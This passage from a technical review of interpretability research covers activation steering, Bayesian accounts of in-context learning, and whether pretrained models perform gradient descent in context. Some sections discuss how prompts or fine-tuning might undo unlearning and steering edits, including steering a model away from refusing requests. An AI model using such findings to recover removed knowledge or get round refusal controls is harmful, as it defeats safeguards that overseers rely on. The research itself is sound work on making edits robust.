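Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) give a reason for this in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. A transformer rescales the final activation to a standard size before it computes the scores for the next token. If the steering vector is far larger than everything else in the running total, little except the vector's direction remains after rescaling. For example, adding (100, 0) to the activations (1, 1) and (−1, 2) gives (101, 1) and (99, 2). Rescaled to length 1, these become roughly (1.00, 0.01)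 and (1.00, 0.02), which are almost identical. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output stops depending on the prompt as the strength grows without limit, provided that the steering acts at every position. No context could undo such steering, but the model would also be useless.

At moderate steering strengths, their results agree with the a·m term. In tests on eleven models, the probability that the output expressed the target concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve as the strength increased. This is independent support, although they studied steering alone and not how it competes with examples.

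Other limits concern the choice of model and vector. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. The vectors may have been poor, or the model may represent the concepts in a way that a single direction doesn't capture, or not represent them at all. The researchers built vectors only by the difference of means. They also found, puzzlingly, that vectors built from prompts that already contained several examples steered the model less than vectors of equal length built from a single question.

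They also name the restriction to two-way concepts as a limitation, and a later paper relaxes it. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate them for six emotions after every sentence. Steering towards sadness also raised the anger ratings and lowered the happiness ratings. The size of such side effects correlated at 0.65 with how close two emotions lay in a map built from the model's own ratings. Steering therefore shifts a group of related beliefs, which a formula with one target and one alternative can't represent.

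In the same experiments, some steering vectors failed even without opposing examples. These vectors came from a probe, a simple predictor that estimates the model's ratings from its activations. When the experimenters added such a vector at a single layer, later layers cancelled its effect. Steering worked when they added vectors across seven layers, or when they used a difference-of-means vector at one layer. The constant a therefore depends on the vector as well as the concept, and it can be close to zero.

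### Whether the model has to be Bayesian

Researchers disagree about how closely language models follow Bayes' rule. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested one of its consequences. Suppose a model reads the results of 50 coin flips and predicts the next one. It then makes up the next 49 flips itself and predicts flip 100. Averaged over many repetitions, the two predictions should agree, because invented flips contain no new information. Falck and colleagues ran such tests on artificial data with models including Llama 2 and GPT-4. The predictions agreed over short stretches of invented data but drifted over longer ones in some settings. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

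Exact Bayesian prediction would also ignore the order of independent examples, but language models don't. In Xie and colleagues' small models, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that such effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction but show that the deviations can be small. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a sequence of 256 random binary digits and asked for the next one. After slight smoothing, the model's log loss was only 0.020 bits per digit higher than that of ideal Bayesian prediction; a blind guess has a loss of 1 bit per digit. The model's probabilities were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the frequencies of the digits so far, especially when it had seen few digits.

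That is probably close enough for the steering formula, which accounts for the number of examples but not their order. Bigelow and colleagues averaged over 100 random sets of examples at each point, which should smooth out much of the effect of order. They say the formula fits averages better than raw data, so it could fail badly on a particular prompt even if it is right about the typical one.

More recent results are mixed. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violated Bayes' rule when they updated their probabilities in context. Newer models did far better when they could reason step by step and run code, and calculated some Bayesian answers exactly. But the steering formula concerns how 100 examples shift a model's output in a single forward pass, which is a different skill from calculating a probability explicitly. *Position*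 (2026) attributes the conflicting results to differences in training data and prompt design, and suggests that models may behave in a Bayesian way only in some settings.

### What the account would imply for unlearning

Bigelow and colleagues did not test unlearning, so extending their account to it is a conjecture. The extension would most naturally treat unlearning as lowering the model's prior for some concept, such as "this text comes from an expert", but unlearning could also change what the model answers once it has inferred the concept.

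The two possibilities can produce almost the same test score. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model answers a four-option question correctly 90% of the time if it treats the text as an expert's and 25% of the time otherwise. If it gives the expert concept a probability of 80%, its overall accuracy is 77%. Unlearning that lowers this probability to 2% reduces accuracy to 26%, and a context that returns the probability to 80% returns accuracy to 77%. Suppose instead that unlearning lowers accuracy under the expert concept from 90% to 25%. Overall accuracy is then 25%, and no evidence about who wrote the text can raise it.

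ELM trains a model towards a novice's predictions. This could lower only the prior, but it could just as well change what the model would answer as an expert.

Unlearning could also weaken the evidence. RMU disrupts the activations on forget-set text, including any such text in the prompt, so each example on the topic might count for less, which would mean a smaller γ in the formula. With the values from the worked example, halving γ to 0.25 moves the crossover from 64 shots to 256, as steering at m = −2 does. The two changes differ when the context contains no examples: the probability is 1.8% with the smaller γ and 0.03% with the steering. An experiment would have to measure recovery at many shot counts to tell a lower prior from weaker evidence.

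## The view that context works around an edit and leaves it in place

In the formula for steering and examples, enough examples outweigh the steering term without shrinking it, but the formula doesn't specify how this happens inside the model. The examples might push the activations back towards where they were before steering, or they might produce the same answer in another way, with the vector's effect still in place. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, argue that prompts and steering vectors work by different mechanisms even when the outputs look alike. Their main result is a theorem about which activations a prompt can produce.

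### Activations that no prompt produces

A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the set of all prompts is countable, meaning its members can be listed one after another. At a given layer, a frozen model computes one activation for each token of each prompt, so the activations it can reach without steering are also countable. Activation space is continuous, so almost all of its points are unreachable without steering. Similarly, all fractions can be listed, but a number picked at random from the number line has zero probability of being a fraction.

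Adding a random vector to a reachable activation should therefore give an unreachable one. But experimenters compute steering vectors from the model's own activations, which might make a match more likely. For example, if the set P contains only the text p and N contains only the text n, the steering vector is a(p) − a(n), and adding it to a(n) gives exactly a(p). Mishra and colleagues exclude this case by requiring at least two texts in each set. They prove that, for any two different prompts, the steered activation at a token of one has zero probability of equalling the unsteered activation at a token of the other. Even if a vector is designed to force a match at one token, it almost surely won't produce a match at the next.

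The proof extends a theorem in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at their last token. In both proofs, the prompts are fixed and the question is which weights would make two activations match. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, and its activation is w for prompt A and w² for prompt B. If steering adds 2 to the activation for A, the result equals the unsteered activation for B only when w + 2 = w². This happens only at w = 2 and w = −1, so a randomly chosen weight almost surely gives no match.

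A real transformer has far more weights, but its activations are real-analytic functions of them, which means that near any point each function equals its Taylor series, a kind of infinitely long polynomial. The squared distance between the steered and unsteered activations is then real-analytic too, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like two points on a line or a curve on a plane. A single choice of weights with a nonzero distance shows that it isn't zero for all weights. Mishra and colleagues construct such a choice for every pair of prompts, in the simplest cases by switching off attention and the MLPs so that they can calculate the activations by hand.

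Training starts from random weights, which have zero probability of falling in a given set of measure zero. Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent can reshape the distribution of possible weights but can't give such a set positive probability, so the result also holds for trained models.

The proof has a gap that is probably easy to repair. It assumes that no token position contains the same token in every text of P, or in every text of N. Mishra and colleagues consider this true of all practical sets, but texts in a chat format usually begin with the same marker. The theorem also concerns exact real numbers, whereas computers round them, and Nikolaou and colleagues list coarse rounding among the ways to create a match artificially. Rounding seems to matter little in practice, because Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons between prompts on six models and found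 no two with the same activation.

### Searching for a prompt that matches

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They first used SipIt, a procedure from Nikolaou and colleagues that reconstructs a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one that produces the observed activation, and moves to the next position.

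SipIt recovered the prompts from unsteered activations in all three models, but on steered activations it always failed at the first token. When Mishra and colleagues instead accepted the closest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and unsteered models answered these reconstructed prompts normally. Steering had therefore moved the activations away from those of the original text without bringing them closer to those of any other text the search tried. But SipIt searches only prompts of the original length, so it can't show whether a long series of examples would produce activations closer to the steered ones.

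A second experiment tested that possibility. Mishra and colleagues steered each model away from refusing requests and recorded its activations at every token of ten test requests and the steered responses. They then ran the unsteered model on the same requests and responses, preceded by 1 to 64 examples of the steered behaviour. Because the requests and responses were identical in both runs, they could compare the activations token by token. They measured the L2 (straight-line) distance between the two activation vectors at each token and averaged it over the tokens.

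With 32 and 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B behaved more like the steered model, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. The average distance between them was smallest with no examples and grew as Mishra and colleagues added more. On Qwen, Gemma and a version of Llama with weights rounded to 4 bits, the distance also rose, but only slightly. In a separate check, Llama reproduced a steered response word for word, but its activations at those tokens still didn't match the steered model's.

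The growing distance supports a different mechanism less strongly than it appears to, because L2 distance counts every difference equally, whether or not it affects the behaviour. Suppose that steering moves an activation from (1, 1) to (3, 1), and that only the first number affects the behaviour. A context that moves the original activation to (3, 4) has the same effect on behaviour as steering, but the result is 3 away from the steered activation, farther than the original activation, which is 2 away.

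Any text as long as sixty-four examples, placed before a request, will change the activations in ways unrelated to the behaviour. Unrelated text of the same length would have been a useful control, but the baseline had no preceding text. The behavioural score was also crude, because it counted any response without the usual refusal phrases as a success, even if the response didn't resemble the steered one.

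### Exact and approximate matches

An exact match is a strict requirement. In the model with one weight, w = 2.001 fails it, although the two activations differ by only 0.003. If a difference of less than 0.01 counted as a match, every weight from 1.997 to 2.003 would pass, and a random weight would have some chance of falling in that range. Similarly, a random number is almost never a fraction, but there are always fractions arbitrarily close to it.

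Real prompts can't come arbitrarily close to every activation, because context windows are finite. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^2000 prompts of 400 tokens, enough to put one in every cell of a grid that divides each of 2,000 dimensions into ten. Their activations surely aren't spread so evenly, so we can't conclude that a close match exists, but we also can't rule one out just because prompts are countable. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate closeness to future work.

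A close match might be good enough. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes plateaus around ordinary activations, where small changes have little effect on later layers, although the model is more sensitive in some directions than in others. Shih and colleagues' effective steering vectors were far larger than natural changes, so they probably went well beyond any such plateau.

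Other work suggests that an instruction does act much like an added vector, at least on average. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave six models of up to about 8 billion parameters the same texts or images under different instructions. They looked for a rule that would turn the activations under one instruction into those under another. Adding one fixed vector explained the largest share of the change, but reproducing how the activations were arranged relative to one another required an affine map, which also multiplies each activation by a matrix. They studied only instructions without worked examples, so the result may not extend to many-shot prompts.

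The match is worse at the level of individual tokens. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how much an instruction to be sycophantic shifted the activations of Llama-3.2-3B. The shift was large at some tokens and almost absent at others, while the usual steering method adds the same vector at every token. Steering imitated prompts better when its strength varied from token to token. If opposing examples also act unevenly, they would overcorrect a constant steering vector at some tokens and barely affect it at others.

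Ordinary steering also seems to move activations more than slightly away from natural ones. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses simple calendar problems, such as finding the day four days after Monday, to compare moving activations in a straight line with moving them along a curved surface fitted to natural activations. The straight path produced outputs far from the model's normal ones, while the curved path produced outputs closer to them.

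Steering can imitate a prompt more easily than a prompt can imitate steering, because an experimenter can choose any vector but a prompt has to consist of tokens. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) consider one attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) and hold the activations it reads fixed. They prove that, under a mild condition, changing the activation of one existing token can exactly reproduce the effect of adding a token to the prompt. The same change also works for some other states of the token being processed, and elsewhere the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from those states. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the error tended to increase with the number of prompt tokens being imitated. Zhu and Zhu don't claim that steering and prompting are equivalent across a whole model.

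### From imitating steering to undoing it

Mishra and colleagues asked whether a prompt can make an unsteered model imitate a steered one. Undoing steering requires the reverse, a context that returns a steered model to its unsteered state. They didn't test this, and their many-shot experiment gave steered models no examples. Any conclusion about undoing steering must therefore be inferred from their theorem, and it depends on which unsteered state the context has to restore.

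One possible target is the unsteered model's state when given only the question. The theorem covers any two different prompts, so it applies when one is the examples plus the question, with steering, and the other is the question alone, without steering. The probability that the two states match exactly is zero. The earlier example of perfect cancellation worked only because its numbers fitted exactly.

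The other target is the state of the unsteered model after it reads the same examples and question. The theorem doesn't cover identical prompts, but if steering acts at a single layer, we can compare the two models directly. Before that layer, their activations are identical because the text is the same and the steering vector hasn't been added yet. At the steered layer, the activations therefore differ by exactly the steering vector, whatever the text contains. Only later layers could remove the difference.

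Later layers partly restore steered activations without help from the context. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that after a vector was added at one layer, the cosine similarity between steered and unsteered activations rose back towards 1 over the following layers. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The component along the added vector also shrank exponentially. Repeating these measurements in a steered model, with and without opposing examples in the context, would show whether context helps to restore the activations approximately.

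The theorem does not cover unlearning, because it assumes that both runs use the same weights. If an unlearning method changes only some layers, the layers below them still compute their original activations, so context has nothing to restore there. Context could also bypass the changed layers, most obviously by stating the missing fact, which the model can then repeat without having it stored in its weights.

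### What the two accounts disagree about

Mishra and colleagues argue that their results challenge the belief account because steering and in-context learning aren't mechanistically equivalent. But the belief account predicts how often a behaviour occurs, which requires only that the log-odds be correct. The activations (3, 1) and (3, 4) from the earlier example would give the same log-odds. According to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), many different interventions on the activations lead to indistinguishable behaviour, so a theory can predict behaviour correctly without specifying which activations produced it.

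In both accounts the edit stays in place, since the steering term in Bigelow and colleagues' formula never shrinks. Both therefore differ from the idea that examples gradually cancel an edit as training would. But if a direction in the activations represents the behaviour, which is an assumption of the belief account, examples of the behaviour should move the activations along that direction, even as they move them further away in other directions. The total L2 distance can't show whether this happens.

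The belief account has good evidence that context can undo steering in the weakest sense, which is matching the unedited model's outputs. Mishra and colleagues have strong evidence against context restoring the activations exactly. Their evidence against it restoring them approximately is indirect, because it comes from examples that imitated steering in models with 1 billion parameters or fewer. A direct test would give a steered model examples that oppose the steering, then check whether its later layers compute from the same values as the unsteered model's.

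## Whether pretrained language models perform gradient descent in context

Small transformers trained only on regression problems can learn something very close to gradient descent. Models such as GPT and Llama train on ordinary text and develop the ability to learn from examples in a prompt along the way. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that these models also implicitly fine-tune themselves as they read. If they do, the effect of fine-tuning an edited model should roughly predict the effect of giving it many examples in a prompt. Other researchers have since disputed both the argument and the measurements behind this proposal.

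### Attention written as a weight update

The argument begins with an ordinary linear layer, which multiplies its input x by a matrix W₀. Training on examples adds an update to W₀. Backpropagation, which computes gradients by working backwards from the model's output, builds the update from two vectors per example: the layer's input xᵢ and an error signal eᵢ, which shows how the layer's output should have changed. After training, the layer computes:

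(W₀ + Σ eᵢxᵢᵀ)x = W₀x + Σ eᵢ(xᵢᵀx)

On the right-hand side, the layer compares the new input with each old one and adds up the error signals, weighting each by how closely its old input matches the new one. This is linear attention, with the old inputs as keys and the error signals as values.

Dai and colleagues run the same algebra in reverse. They drop the softmax from an attention head, so that its output splits into a sum over the question's tokens and a sum over the examples' tokens. For a query q, they write the question's part as W₀q. If the example tokens have keys kᵢ and values vᵢ, the head computes:

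W₀q + Σ vᵢ(kᵢᵀq) = (W₀ + Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q

Suppose two example tokens have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values (2, 0) and (0, 4), and the query is (3, 1). Attention adds 3·(2, 0) and 1·(0, 4), which gives (6, 4). The matrix Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ has rows (2, 0) and (0, 4), and multiplying it by the query also gives (6, 4). Reading the examples therefore has the same effect on this head as adding that matrix to W₀.

In this dual form, the values take the place of the error signals, but the equation doesn't require them to be errors and would hold just as well for random values. Von Oswald and colleagues chose the matrices in their linear-attention construction so that the values would be errors, whereas GPT's values are whatever pretraining produced. W₀ isn't a stored weight here either, because it depends on the question's tokens. Like Dherin and colleagues' identity, the dual form rewrites the effect of context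 as a weight change but doesn't show that the change lowers any loss.

### Similarity to fine-tuning

The case for implicit fine-tuning therefore depends on experiments. Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification tasks, including judging whether a sentence is positive or negative (SST2) and sorting news by topic (AGNews). Each model received up to 32 examples, either in the prompt or as training data. To keep fine-tuning close to the dual form, they trained only the matrices that produce keys and values, and showed the model each example once, in the same order as in the prompt.

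They then compared the two procedures in four ways:

| Measure | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the answers corrected by fine-tuning that in-context learning also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Cosine similarity between the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0, for random changes |
| Cosine similarity between attention scores within the question | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355, for the model before fine-tuning |
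| Rank correlation between attention to the example tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0, for random attention |

The fine-tuned model has no examples in its prompt to attend to, so for the rank correlation, Dai and colleagues compared the model's query for the test question with the queries it had computed for the training tokens.

The 85.6% overstates the agreement, because a method that answers most questions correctly will also answer most of the questions that fine-tuning corrected. On SST2, in-context learning in the smaller model got 91.8% of those questions right, but it got 92.7% of all questions right. The overlap was more convincing on SST5, a sentiment task with five labels, where it got 66.7% of the corrected questions right and 45.0% of all questions.

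The two procedures also differed considerably in accuracy. The smaller model's average accuracy over the six tasks was 55.4% without examples, 64.2% after fine-tuning and 75.5% with the examples in the prompt. If in-context learning is a form of fine-tuning, it is much more effective than the fine-tuning in this comparison.

Gradient descent often works better with momentum, which averages recent gradients, so Dai and colleagues added a running average of past values to attention. In a model with 350 million parameters, this raised average in-context accuracy from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the change also makes the model favour recent tokens, which they acknowledge is known to help language models, so the gain is only weak evidence that the model performs gradient descent in context.

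### Whether the order of examples matters

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) argues that two learning procedures are equivalent only if they respond in the same way when the examples are reordered. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples before it changes the weights, so their order makes no difference. In a GPT-style model, activations at each example can depend on earlier examples but not later ones, so reordering the examples can change the answer.

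To measure sensitivity to order, they gave LLaMA-7B eight AGNews examples in ten different orders and computed how much the probability of each token in the vocabulary varied across those orders. In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than fine-tuning on the same eight examples for 200 passes. This was true whether the fine-tuning used full-batch gradient descent, SGD or Adam. The last two are common variants that here updated the weights after every two examples.

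Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, reply that order also affects gradient descent when it takes the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning did. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. Example A pairs an input of 1 with a target of 2, and example B pairs the same input with a target of 0. Training on A and then B moves the weight to 1 and back to 0.5, whereas training on B and then A leaves it at 0 and then moves it to 1. Full-batch gradient descent reaches 0.5 in either order.

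The reply refutes the logical argument, but the measurements are still some evidence of a difference, because SGD and Adam also depend on order and were much less sensitive to it than in-context learning. However, their sensitivity fell as training went on, which is expected if one set of weights can fit all eight examples and repeated passes lead towards it. A single pass with one example at a time would have been a fairer comparison.

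Shen and colleagues also compared output probabilities on AGNews and three other tasks. With one example, fine-tuning and in-context learning could reach similar accuracy, but their ten most probable tokens overlapped little. Two in-context runs with the same examples in different orders agreed with each other more than either agreed with fine-tuning. The gap was about the same in four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. To test whether in-context learning might update only part of the model, they also trained just the value matrix of a single layer, and the gap remained. They could not try every possible part, and training for 200 passes may poorly approximate the few steps that could fit in a forward pass.

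Their objections to the hand-built constructions are weaker. Von Oswald and colleagues' key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at LLaMA's size, and LLaMA's actual matrices are much less sparse. But rotating the coordinates of the activations can turn a sparse matrix into a dense one that does the same computation, so the number of zeros doesn't show which algorithm a model uses.

### Faults in the similarity scores

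Deutch and colleagues repeated Dai and colleagues' comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found that two of the measures were misleading. To measure changes in attention output, Dai and colleagues had rescaled each output to length 1 before subtracting the output without examples. Because of the rescaling, the subtraction does not fully remove the output without examples, and what remains makes unrelated changes look similar.

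For example, let the original output be (1, 0, 0). Suppose the prompt adds (0, √3, 0) and fine-tuning adds (0, 0, √3). These changes are at right angles, so their cosine similarity should be 0. But both new outputs have length 2, so rescaling halves them, and subtracting the original then gives:

- in-context learning: (−1/2, √3/2, 0)
- fine-tuning: (−1/2, 0, √3/2)

The cosine similarity between these is 0.25, higher than both averages that Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues left out the rescaling, the average over the six tasks fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

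The comparison of attention scores had a different fault. It used the scores themselves rather than the changes in them, so two procedures that barely altered the model would look very similar. Comparing the changes lowered the average similarity from 0.435 to 0.267.

Random changes were also too easy a baseline to beat. Deutch and colleagues ran the same tests on a model with random weights, which can't learn in context. On the five tasks they report, the changes in its attention output resembled those from fine-tuning about as closely as the trained model's did, with an average similarity of 0.09 for both. A model with trained embeddings but otherwise random layers scored slightly higher, at 0.12. On this measure, the similarity must come from something other than a learned ability to do gradient descent, such as the architecture or the text that both procedures process.

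The result for attention scores was less damaging. The trained model averaged 0.22 and the random one 0.15, although the random model scored slightly higher on two of the five tasks. Some of the similarity may therefore come from training, but the experiment covers only one small model.

### Information from higher layers

A forward pass also can't copy the order in which backpropagation works. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output, so the update to layer 5 depends on what layers 6 and above do. In a forward pass, layer 5 receives only the results of layers 1 to 4, including their results at earlier tokens. Deutch and colleagues call this restriction layer causality.

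They designed a version of gradient descent that satisfies it. The procedure passes each layer's output directly to the matrix that normally turns the final activation into token scores, which produces an early prediction of the next token. The error of that prediction updates only the layer that produced it, because the procedure stops the gradient from flowing to earlier layers. The model trains on one token at a time.

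On average, this variant resembled in-context learning more closely than ordinary gradient descent did. Average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for changes in attention output and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention scores, but both similarities fell on AGNews. The variant also produces much larger gradients, which could raise similarity for reasons unrelated to layer causality. Deutch and colleagues call the results mixed and conclude that a looser correspondence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains possible.

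They also clear up an ambiguity in the debate about what gradient descent changes. Dai and colleagues say it changes the transformer itself, whereas von Oswald and colleagues say it changes a small model, such as a linear regression, whose weights exist only in the activations. Such a model has no higher layers that its updates must depend on, so layer causality is no obstacle. Evidence against the first claim therefore doesn't refute the second, but the second has little support outside simple problems. In a comment on the Alignment Forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald limited his study's claim to attention-only transformers on the simple problems it examined.

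### A faster method than gradient descent

Even on regression problems, larger transformers may use a better algorithm than gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared transformers with an iterative form of Newton's method. Newton's method is second-order, meaning it uses the curvature of the loss (how quickly the slope changes) as well as the slope, while gradient descent uses only the slope.

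For the earlier regression examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), the direct solution was 10/5 = 2. Iterative Newton finds 1/5 without dividing, by repeatedly replacing an estimate m with 2m − 5m². The weight is then 10m. Starting with m = 0.1, and with gradient descent at the same learning rate as before, the weights are:

| Step | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
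| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 4 | 1.9375 | 1.99997 |

Gradient descent halves the error at every step. Newton's method squares the relative error, which goes from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536. In general, the number of steps needed to reach an error of ε grows in proportion to:

- gradient descent: κ · log(1/ε)
- iterative Newton: log κ + log log(1/ε)

Here κ is the condition number, the ratio between the inputs' variation in their most and least variable directions.

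Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model, with softmax attention and MLPs, on regression problems with 20 input dimensions and up to 40 examples. They then trained a separate output step for each layer to read off that layer's prediction. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer improved the prediction about as much as three Newton iterations would. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the model's predictions grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

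The contrast was greatest when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others (κ = 100). Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer did about as well as 21 Newton iterations, just as it had when κ was 1. The transformer has only twelve layers, so it can't be running plain gradient descent with one step per layer.

These results don't single out Newton's method, because BFGS, another fast method, tracked the model's progress across layers in a similar way, and Fu and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They also prove that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers, but that construction performs one iteration per layer, while the trained model progressed about three times as fast. They mention later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024), in which a variant of gradient descent reached second-order rates. Gradient descent and second-order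 methods are therefore less distinct than the comparison with plain gradient descent suggests.

### Nearest neighbours

More recently, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, asked whether in-context learning in language models behaves more like a classifier trained by gradient descent or like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the labels of the most similar examples. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat on six classification datasets. For each question, they retrieved up to 30 similar examples and gave the same examples to the language model, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a simple logistic regression classifier, which they used to represent gradient descent.

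The conclusion that in-context learning is closer to nearest neighbours than to logistic regression is based on a tiny difference. With ten examples, GPT-4o-mini's average agreement was 0.49 with the nearest-neighbour vote and 0.48 with logistic regression, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On two of the six datasets, logistic regression was closer. Logistic regression also used word frequencies, while a neural network chose the neighbours by meaning, so the small difference might come from the inputs and not the learning method.

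The two hypotheses also overlap. The single gradient step worked out earlier weights each example's answer by how well its input matches the query, much as a nearest-neighbour vote does, so comparing final labels can hardly distinguish the two.

There is clearer evidence that the models use prior knowledge. On SST-2 with ten examples, the two classifiers scored 72% and 73%, while the three language models scored between 90% and 93%. The language models tended to agree more with the classifiers on datasets where the retrieved examples were more relevant to the question. Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest that models fall back on what they learned in pretraining when the examples are less helpful. An edit changes what the model falls back on, so less relevant examples might leave the edit with more influence.

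Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2025) found that rare examples influenced language models more than common ones. Gradient descent would produce this pattern, because a larger prediction error gives a larger gradient. But Bayes' rule can produce it too, since surprising evidence often shifts beliefs further, so the result is consistent with both accounts.

### Examples with scores

Some prompts show a model several of its earlier attempts at one task, each with a score, and ask for a better one. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) compares this with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm. REINFORCE changes a model's weights to make outputs with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely.

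They construct a linear-attention layer whose keys contain only the scores. Its output adds up the attempts in proportion to their scores:

new activation = old activation + (η/N) Σ rᵢyᵢ

Here yᵢ is the vector for attempt i, rᵢ is its score, N is the number of attempts and η acts as a learning rate. If rᵢ is measured relative to the average score and the matrix that produces the token scores is the identity, this equals a REINFORCE update to the activation. Like von Oswald and colleagues' construction, this one proves that suitable weights exist, but Kaneko and Baldwin don't claim that pretrained models have them.

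Kaneko and Baldwin tested pretrained models with up to 70 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rank correlation between an attempt's score and the change in its log-probability ranged from 0.52 in Qwen3-4B to 0.74 in Llama3-70B. Shuffling the scores reduced the correlation to about zero, so the models were using the scores. Kaneko and Baldwin also fine-tuned models with one REINFORCE step on the same eight attempts. In every model and task they compared, the resulting changes in log-probability had a cosine similarity above 0.45 with the changes produced by the prompt.

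That is far higher than the corrected scores for ordinary examples, but it compares the probabilities of eight outputs instead of internal activations. Any procedure that favours high-scoring attempts would show some agreement with REINFORCE. The prompt also ended by asking for a higher score, so a model that just followed this instruction could produce a similar pattern. A similarity score for another rule that favours good attempts would show how much of the agreement is specific to REINFORCE.

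### Consequences for edited models

The evidence is against pretrained language models fine-tuning themselves in the way Dai and colleagues proposed. Whether they run gradient descent on some smaller internal model is still an open question. We couldn't infer from either answer whether context can overcome steering or unlearning, and all of these experiments used models with neither.

Context can outweigh an edit even if the model doesn't perform gradient descent in context. Suppose steering makes a model call every review negative, and the prompt contains ten positive reviews with correct labels. A mechanism that copies the labels of similar examples would label another positive review correctly, and so would one that weighs the examples as evidence about the task.

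A model that performs gradient descent in context could still fail to overcome an edit. The examples might not contradict the edit, or the model might have too few layers above the edit to correct it.

In-context learning differs from fine-tuning because each layer in a forward pass depends only on the layers below it. When researchers fine-tune a model that has been steered or unlearned at layer 20, the error at the output can change the weights of layers 1 to 19 to compensate. In a forward pass, those layers can respond to the examples, but they aren't affected by the edit at layer 20 until the model generates a token and takes it as input. Before then, only the layers above can respond to the edit.

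The 88% recovery that Deeb and Roger obtained by fine-tuning therefore can't be used to predict how much a prompt would recover. A useful test would give an edited model the same examples, once as a prompt and once as training data, and measure how far each moves the activations back towards those of the original model. It would also need a control with unrelated examples of the same length, because random weights scored so well in Deutch and colleagues' experiment.

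## Whether a model can recover while steering is still being applied

If steering pushes an answer off course, the model can read what it has written and respond to it while the steering continues. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports that one large model sometimes gets back on course this way, without examples or instructions.

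### Restarts in the middle of an answer

McKenzie and colleagues gave five models 38 everyday "explain how" prompts, on topics such as adding fractions and organizing a closet, and steered each model towards an unrelated topic as it answered. They took the steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction and a rough label, such as "culinary terms". The researchers excluded features that the prompt would naturally activate, and abstract features, whose effects are harder to recognise as off-topic.

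Weak steering hardly changes an answer, and very strong steering produces gibberish. For each feature, McKenzie and colleagues therefore looked for the strength at which a model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100. A separate model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored the attempts and counted a new one only when the steered model wrote explicitly that it was starting again. An answer counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first.

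In one trial, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while steering pushed it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, although the second still included a stray mention of Snell's law, from optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 trials. About half of the restarts improved the answer, so the model recovered in 3.8% of all trials. The four smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models, each recovered in under 1%. Without steering, no restarts occurred in 7,892 trials. Steering directions built from Wikipedia articles gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6%, but that is only about ten recoveries in 278 answers.

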